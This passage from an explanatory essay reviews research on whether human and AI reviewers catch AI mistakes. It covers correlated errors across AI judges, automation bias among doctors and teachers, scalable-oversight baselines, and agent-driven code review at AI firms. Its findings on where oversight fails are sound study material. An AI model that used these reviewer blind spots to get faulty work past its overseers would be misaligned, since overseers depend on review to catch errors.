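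These are correlations, and some have simpler explanations. Someone who already has Claude open for one task may just use it for the next. More importantly, the main tests combine AI work with and without human review, so they support the idea that AI tasks cluster but don't show that the human checks between them disappear. When the researchers repeated the neighbour test for fully automated tasks alone, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant.

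### Why not use a second AI?

If people's time is the main expense, a firm could have AI do the checking instead. This can help even when a model checks its own work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, and they flagged 70. Because all 89 were vulnerable, the test couldn't measure false alarms, so it doesn't show whether such a check would meet the break-even condition.

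How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 percent. If they miss exactly the same faults, both will miss 10 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 1 percent plus 9 percent times the correlation between their misses.

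*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two code reviewers' misses were correlated as strongly, they would jointly miss about 4.5 percent of faults, compared with 10 percent for one reviewer alone and 1 percent for two whose misses were independent.

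Adding judges to a panel soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, nine carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

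Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent ones on a separate task with fixed correct answers. Kohli warns that code review could differ.

Other panels have given similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, got 2.6 effective votes from 21 configurations. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so using models from a second supplier helped somewhat. The panel also outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's panel mostly did not.

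*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two better models may still miss less in total, because each makes fewer mistakes, but the second adds less than its accuracy would suggest.

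The best evidence for redundancy comes from writing code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic 1986 experiment by having AI agents write many versions of the same missile-defence program, then running the 48 acceptable versions on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The human programmers in the original experiment had shared failures too, so correlated errors are not unique to AI.

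However, people's reviews do seem to overlap less than AI reviews. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from Nature journals. They paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21 percent of these pairs, two humans in about 3 percent, and an AI and a human in about 5 percent. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, which may have pushed them towards the same obvious ones. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, wrote better criticisms on average than each paper's top-rated human. But because humans tend to raise different points, adding one to a panel of AIs can be worthwhile even if the human is the weakest reviewer.

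The trouble in the bank's case was a missing fact, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small experiment. One bug planted in the code broke a medical record-keeping rule that the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis. None of the four AI reviewers found it in five attempts each. However, two of the four came from the same model family, and a newer model might well know a published rule like this one.

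The bank's arrangement with the card network is harder to catch, because it may not be written down anywhere the agents can look. In that case, more AI reviewers working from the same files would also miss it. Someone from the payments team could have caught it, even if they were much worse than the agents at finding bugs.

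## Do people catch the mistakes of an AI that reviews for them?

Whether a human check meets the break-even condition depends on how people behave after an AI gives its answer. Psychologists first studied this in aviation. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had people fly simulated flights with an automated aid, and distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the aid gives no warning of a problem and the person does nothing about it. In an error of commission, the aid recommends something wrong and the person does it without checking other evidence. Romeo and Conti still use the distinction in their 2025 review of 35 experiments, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*.

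The bank's engineer made an error of omission if they approved the change because the reviewing agent had raised no alarm. It would have been an error of commission if the agent had demanded a harmful change to sound code and the engineer had made it. Omissions seem harder to avoid. In one set of experiments that Romeo and Conti review, people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm, which at least gives them a place to look.

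### Checking figures and grades

In *Bias in the Loop*, one of the largest recent experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make on this task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

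Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who flagged every figure without looking would have scored 57 percent.

How often they caught a mistake depended heavily on its type. They caught 82 percent of garbled numbers and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the mistakes they could see only by applying the reporting rules, although the rules were on every screen. With so few tables, one confusing example can change these figures a lot. Still, the bank's problem was closer to the last type, since the agent made no copying errors but misunderstood what the limit was for.

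Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one. This small extra effort made them flag fewer figures. They missed more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others). In many review tools, too, approving takes one click but objecting requires writing a paragraph. Whether this extra effort does harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of error is.

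About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate, although they also overruled more correct figures. But the AI was wrong on four of the seven scored tables, so doubting it was right more often than not. The same sceptics could do more harm than good when checking an AI that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

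A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group working without AI suggestions, so they could not measure how many errors the suggestions caused.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of believing that an AI made a mistake. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The fair grade was 8 in one version, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, making it too lenient.

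When an overly harsh grade was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points away from the fair one on average. When it was attributed to the AI, the gap was about 0.3 points (22 percent) wider. For the lenient grade, the gap was 1.9 points with a colleague and 1.8 with the AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

The AI label was therefore the smaller part of the problem, because people shift their judgement towards a number they are shown, whoever wrote it. The suggested grade was three points off, and the teachers ended up about half that far from the fair grade even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake.

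Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers treated harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence is weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which fits the explanation poorly. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

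The teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade, scoring about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result with radiologists, who rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality but still relied on it. Reviewers who say they distrust AI may therefore still not overrule it.

### Doctors with faulty advice

One might expect training in the weaknesses of AI to help more than general distrust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's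 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8 to 20. If all the loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases.

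However, the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct diagnoses, so part of the gap reflects help that the other doctors didn't get. The trial does not show whether flawed advice made the doctors who received it worse than they would have been alone, or whether untrained doctors would have done worse still.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues dealt with the first problem by having every doctor answer alone before seeing the AI's response. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, an AI assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned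 23 right ones.

That is a good result for AI as a helper. The published counts also show how the doctors would have done as CORA's reviewers:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

The doctors caught 34 percent of CORA's wrong answers (31 of 92) and overrode 10 percent of its correct ones (67 of 644). They spoiled about twice as many answers as they repaired, so they failed the break-even condition. Accepting every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5 percent, five points more than the doctors scored with its help.

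The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the questions came from existing test sets that the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, CORA scored only 62 percent with a model from the same family. The question formats differ too much to compare the scores directly, but doctors would have more errors to correct with an AI that scored 62 percent.

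CORA's citations had a mixed effect. In cases where the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they judged that no citation supported CORA's, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to good or bad citations, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously.

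It was generally sensible for doctors to trust an answer when they saw support for it in the citations. When most of the doctors rating a question saw such support, CORA was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise. But doctors who trusted these answers were misled when a citation only seemed to support a wrong one.

### When checking is easier than doing

Citations worked better in an experiment on default judgments, which courts can issue against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Superior Court sends its staff up to 30,000 debt-collection requests a year to review. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 percent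 had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

They then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 percent less time.

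| Requirement | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the legal time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
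| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Students with the assistant did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. The margins were small and not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction from CORA's. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they followed some wrong recommendations where unassisted students would have been right.

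Several features of the task made checking an answer easier than finding it. The files averaged about 55 pages, so finding the date of the last payment could take a long search, while confirming it took a glance at a highlighted sentence. The students saved the most time on requirements that meant searching for a particular fact. They saved less on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning, and on evidence of agreement, which is usually in one place. Neither of those savings was statistically significant.

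The quotes were also hard to fake. The assistant extracted possible evidence, searched the original file for each passage, and discarded any it could not find before writing its recommendation. Because the questions were narrow, the right quote often contained the answer. A sentence stating the date of the last payment shows what date the company alleged, whereas a doctor who reads a textbook passage about a rash must still decide whether the patient has that rash.

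Even so, a quote can only show that something is in the file. If the assistant reports that a document is missing, the reviewer may have to search for it. A correct quote also does not show whether another page contradicts it. At the bank, an agent could have accurately quoted the line with the 90-day limit without revealing the arrangement with the card network.

Worledge and colleagues also have little evidence on the most serious defects. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Unassisted students rejected eight of these and assisted students nine. The assistant helped more with inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Unassisted students caught 11 out of 18, and assisted students caught 17. Much of the remaining improvement came from assisted students rejecting fewer valid cases.

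The students were new to the work, but they had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, neither of which is standard at the court. Even the unassisted students were stricter than the court was. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. We do not yet know whether court attorneys with four minutes per case would check the quotes as carefully.

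### Deferring to the AI as a baseline

Anyone with enough time and training can check a court file. Research on scalable oversight addresses the harder problem of how people, usually with help from AI, can supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check unaided. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this problem with 106 freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

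For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each choice was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list made no significant difference. Participants with it got 73 percent of the questions right, and those without it got 74 percent. GPT-4's answers were 75 percent correct, so a participant who accepted them all would have scored slightly above both groups' averages and saved about 16 hours of research.

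Researching GPT-4's answers helped participants tell right ones from wrong ones to some extent, because their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. But on average, they were still more confident in a wrong answer after trying to verify it than before. Many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had not understood a legal question well enough to settle it, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

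GPT-4's research questions were part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39 percent of the questions it wrote for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Recchia and colleagues also reconsidered an apparent success of oversight, an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and co-authors in which people chatting with a language model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues suspect that on factual questions, many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't.

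A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the AI on the rest can seem to be overseeing it. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the AI is right 75 percent of the time on any set of questions. Answering those 40 and deferring on the other 60 gives 40 + 45 = 85 right answers. That is ten more than the AI would get alone, although the person has never examined any of its arguments. If the questions are harder and the person knows only five answers, the total drops to about 76. The strategy adds nothing on questions the person cannot answer, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for.

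In support of their suspicion, Recchia and colleagues found that people sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5 on average) than in those that ended in a wrong one (5.6). This is not conclusive, because harder questions could also produce longer conversations. They found no such pattern in a reading task, where people had little knowledge of their own to draw on.

They conclude that an oversight method should have to do better than simply deferring to the AI. They knew of no public test in which a method had done so with human judges and a leading AI model free to argue for the answer it believed. Their own null results cover only simple methods, two-choice questions, mostly non-expert judges and a model that is now old. They did not test multi-round debates between AI models, for example, and they caution against drawing conclusions about scalable oversight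 as a whole.

Comparison with AI alone has also changed how researchers view human–AI teams. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise, human–AI combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to do worse than the better one on decisions and outperform it on creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone no longer showed a clear average loss.

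Later medical research has mostly fitted this pattern. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found no advantage for teams of doctors and AI over AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials, one on managing patients' care and one on diagnosis, in which AI improved doctors' performance. The doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

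An organisation can therefore report truthfully that its staff do better with AI, even if the AI would do better alone. Comparing staff performance with and without AI is the right way to decide whether to buy it. To decide whether human review catches more errors than it introduces, the organisation needs to compare the AI's results with and without that review.

### What makes people catch more

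In their review, Romeo and Conti identify the effort people put into checking as one of the main influences on whether they catch an AI's mistakes. In a study of hiring decisions, people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better choices, and warning people that the system could be wrong led them to check more. Another experiment tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice: having them answer first, making them wait for the AI's suggestion, or showing it only if they asked. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less because they took more mental effort.

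People who see an AI's suggestion before answering tend to defer to it. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found this even among doctors. Having people answer first could reduce this deference, but it involves a trade-off. In another study in the review, doctors were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's advice first, though wrong advice also influenced them more. When doctors answered first, some clung to their own view, and others became too trusting of the AI after it agreed with them.

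Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes less than their popularity suggests. Romeo and Conti found that people often treat an explanation as a reason to trust the system rather than a way to test its answer. Complicated explanations take more effort to follow, and very simple ones can be especially misleading when the AI is wrong. An experiment with maze puzzles suggests that explanations do help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. The quotes in the default-judgment study fit that description.

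Expertise offers more protection, but only some. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. According to Romeo and Conti, experience reduced errors of commission, but errors of omission were similar in all the groups.

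Experts can also err by overriding an AI that is right. Medical Economics notes that highly trained people have the strongest tendency to override algorithms, even those known to be more accurate. A senior reviewer may therefore catch a larger share of an AI's mistakes than a junior one, but also override a larger share of its correct judgments.

A little knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, may be worse than none. In an experiment with 9,000 people identifying aircraft, those who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, while those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much. Those who knew most had the best balance. A short course on AI could conceivably move staff from avoiding its advice to relying on it too much.

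Mental load and time pressure make people rely more on AI, and people trust a system more when its output is harder to verify. They also trust accurate systems more, which makes the remaining errors easier to miss. Even a conscientious engineer with 40 long changes to approve before lunch would find it hard to catch a rare mistake in one of them.

Three studies in the review found no general tendency to defer to AI. In one, people deciding on teachers' contracts followed an algorithm's advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. In another, police officers tended to accept recommendations that agreed with their own judgment. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies do not account for people who follow wrong advice despite their doubts.

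Both tendencies could be real, and they need different remedies. Telling reviewers to trust AI less will not help much if they accept its answer because they already believed it. The bank's engineer could have made that mistake without trusting the agents at all, because the customer's complaint suggested that the 90-day limit was the problem and the summary gave the same explanation.

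## What has AI changed in code review?

Unlike the people in those experiments, who had to check an AI's answers, software teams can choose how much checking to do. They also usually leave a record of who commented on each change and who approved it. Code review therefore gives unusually good evidence of what happens to human checks when AI does the work.

### A product that needs no human review

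OpenAI has described what may be the fullest delegation of code review so far. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team there, which grew from three engineers to seven, spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the scripts that manage them. By February 2026, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company.

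Suppose one of those users reports a bug. An engineer describes the problem in a prompt, and the agent can then take the change all the way to the end:

1. It reproduces the bug and records a video of the failure.
2. It writes a fix, operates the application to test it and records a second video.
3. It reviews its own change, opens a pull request and asks other agents for reviews.
4. It answers their comments and revises the code until every agent reviewer is satisfied.
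5. It repairs any failures in the automated build.
6. It merges the change, unless it judges that a person needs to decide.

People may review the pull request but don't have to. They still decide which problems deserve attention, turn users' complaints into criteria that a fix must meet, and check whether the product does what they wanted. When an agent gets stuck, an engineer works out which tool or piece of information it lacked and has Codex add it. An engineer who dislikes a coding pattern documents the objection for the agents or has it turned into an automated check that applies to every later change.

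This indirect control works for problems that somebody has anticipated. For the rest, the team relies on escalation, where the agent passes a case to a person to decide. But the agent has to recognize that a case is difficult before it can escalate it. The bank's agent would probably have merged its change without asking anyone, because deleting a 90-day limit that customers complain about doesn't look difficult.

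The agents can use only what they find in the repository, the shared store of a project's code and documents. They can't use an agreement the engineers reached in a chat until someone writes it down there, so the team kept moving its knowledge into the repository. The bank would have had to record its card network arrangement in its own repository before anyone had a reason to think an agent would need it.

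The code also drifted because the agents copied weak patterns they found in it. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote down principles for good code and had background agents look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Lopopolo defends the light checks because corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, but adds that such checks would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. In the break-even calculation, this means that a missed error does this team little harm. That is plausible for a tool that colleagues use, but much less so for code that pays refunds. Lopopolo does not report how many faults reached users, and does not yet know whether the code's structure will hold up over several years.

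### AI as an extra reviewer

Anthropic was more cautious, at least at first, and left approval to people. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a reviewer that the company already ran on nearly every pull request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25.

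After Anthropic began using AI agents to review code, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Engineers marked less than one percent of the agents' findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

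The one percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because engineers can ignore a useless comment without marking it incorrect. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60 percent of the comments people wrote, but on only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of those from AI reviewers. Anthropic's newer reviewer may well do better, but the one percent figure can't show how often developers act on its comments.

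A second figure comes from running the AI reviewer on old code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, estimates that if the AI had reviewed every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai, the company's chat service. Those bugs had got past Anthropic's engineers and whatever checks they used at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But the estimate was made in hindsight. It covers only bugs that caused incidents, leaves out the false alarms that the same reviews would have raised, and assumes that someone would have acted on each warning.

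By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and the company expected human review to become the bottleneck if people could not keep up. Some of its staff already seem to have stopped routinely reviewing code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a post by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, placing the company on the third step of a ladder of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". On the third step, automatic reviews guard the process and people handle only exceptions; on the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

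A test with known answers shows more clearly how much depends on the AI reviewer. In November 2026, three of Anthropic's 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches, or proposed fixes, for the web framework Django for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* All the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but the researchers checked them against stricter tests and classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67 percent of the wrong patches at its low effort setting, 47 percent at medium and 45 percent at high. It rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting.

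The researchers estimate that about one in six patches that pass the standard tests is wrong. If Opus at high effort reviewed 1,000 of them, its results would look roughly like this:

| | Wrong patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 167 | 833 |
| Rejected by Opus | 91 | 48 |
| Accepted by Opus | 76 | 785 |

Opus's review raises the share of correct patches from 83 percent of those submitted to 91 percent of those accepted. A bank that merged whatever Opus accepted would still merge 76 faulty changes. About one in 11 accepted patches is wrong, so by the break-even rule, a person checking them would reduce the number of errors only if their catch rate were more than ten times their false-override rate.

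These numbers probably make Opus look worse than it is. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the acceptances may have been right. Each review also cost about 12 cents and used one general prompt, whereas Anthropic's own system sends several agents. Opus's memory of the official fixes may have distorted the results too. It could reproduce two-thirds of their relevant lines from the bug reports alone. When a review drew on such memories, Opus accepted 71 percent of wrong patches, compared with 46 percent otherwise, though harder patches could explain that difference. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose tool puts an AI review before every upload of code, which gives them little reason to exaggerate the failures.

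### What public repositories record

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied who reviews agent-written pull requests in open-source projects on GitHub. In repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity, 61 percent of 33,596 such pull requests had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59 percent had only AI reviewers.

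This sounds as if people had largely stopped checking. But Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written changes within the same repositories, and there the difference almost disappears:

| Recorded reviewers | Agent-written, all popular repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
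| People and AI | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The percentages here are shares of all pull requests, including unreviewed ones. In the shared repositories, agent-written changes were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones, and people visibly took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each.

The high overall figure comes from the other repositories, where about 74 percent of agent-written changes had no recorded review. Some of these repositories may belong to a single developer with no colleague to ask. Others may have had little review before they used agents. Without data on human-written changes in the same repositories, nobody can tell how much of the 74 percent is due to AI. Whether a change gets reviewed seems to depend much more on the project it belongs to than on whether a person wrote it.

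People did participate differently when an agent had written the change. They were the only reviewers of 17 percent of the human-written changes but 6 percent of the agent-written ones. They steered an AI in 26 percent of their comments on agent-written changes, for instance by telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6 percent of their comments on human-written changes.

Comments that steer an agent are hard to interpret as evidence of oversight. A short command can follow a careful reading, since someone has to notice a fault before telling an agent to repair it, but it can also be just an instruction to run the tests again. Comments that don't steer an agent are no easier to interpret, because Duma and colleagues put detailed criticism in the same category as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Counting comments also misses maintainers who read every line and merge without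 commenting.

It also matters that the collection dates from 2025. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different set of repositories over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that teams merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the level for human-written changes, about 14 percent. Teams apparently often merged agents' work without review at first, then began reviewing it about as often as human-written work.

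Whether these reviews were independent depends on how one counts the person who started the agent. That person was the only human reviewer for 40 percent of agent-written changes, while 21.5 percent of human-written changes were reviewed only by their author. Agent-written changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones if the person who started the agent counts as an outside reviewer, and less if that person counts as the author. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot treats the person as the author, as would most auditors.

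Agarwal and colleagues also point to a study with the opposite trend, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. Both trends could be real. A project may start requiring human review of every change an agent makes while its reviewers put less effort into each review.

Developers merge changes less often when only an AI has reviewed them than when only humans have. Chowdhury and colleagues looked at agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Of the 281 with only AI reviewers, developers merged 45 percent and closed 35 percent without merging. Of the 1,176 with only human reviewers, they merged 68 percent and closed 22 percent without merging. The rest were still open.

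Chowdhury and colleagues blame unhelpful comments when developers abandon changes that only AI has reviewed. In 60 percent of these cases, fewer than a third of the AI's comments mentioned a serious problem such as a crash, a security hole or a design fault. But the researchers identified these problems mainly by keywords, and they did not examine the comments on changes that developers merged after AI-only review. People may also have left some changes unreviewed because they already didn't intend to accept them.

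Other repository data suggest that AI-written code takes more work to get right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review when AI had generated the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that developers later modify agents' code less often than people's code, but that these changes are more often corrections.

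### What happens inside companies

Code review seems to become slower and take more labour at companies that adopt coding agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, which helps businesses track their software engineers' work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

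Their August 2026 version covered 718 firms. It found that review took longer after firms adopted agents, that more changes needed revision and that reviewers commented more. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a November version with 655 firms and data up to August 2026:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
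| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent writing code | −22.7% |
| Labour spent reviewing code | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The estimates suggest that reviewers kept up their effort and weren't rubber-stamping. Review labour grew about as much as the amount of code, so labour per line hardly changed. Combining the figures for comments, pull requests and lines gives roughly 30 percent more comments per line. These are rough calculations from separate estimates.

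Changes waited about 60 percent longer for someone to start reviewing them, and the period from then until approval grew by a similar amount. If reviewers had spent all of that second period reading, total review labour would have more than doubled. Much of it was probably time between rounds, while the reviewer did something else or the author revised the code, so the longer waits do not mean that each reviewer read for 56 percent longer.

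The most encouraging result is that the number of bug reports stayed flat. If people had approved a third more pull requests without checking them carefully, and many of those needed more correction than before, users would probably have reported more bugs. Woodruff, a software blogger, had written earlier the same week that most teams approve changes without really reviewing them, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

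Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay for this tracking may be more disciplined than others, and that counting bug reports is a poor way to measure serious outages, on which the paper has no data. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed did mention outages after AI-generated changes, and that engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code. Bug reports can also come late. The bank's double refunds might go unnoticed until someone reconciled the accounts, since few customers would complain about being refunded twice.

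The estimates are still changing. In the August version, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase in completed tasks of more than 12 percent, a limit below their November estimate. But in both versions, the amount of code increased much more than the amount of finished work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They found that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 180 percent. Projects rose by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose somewhat, but total app use did not increase.

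Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to the steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. Suppose that AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and matter equally. The standard formula for such a process is then:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

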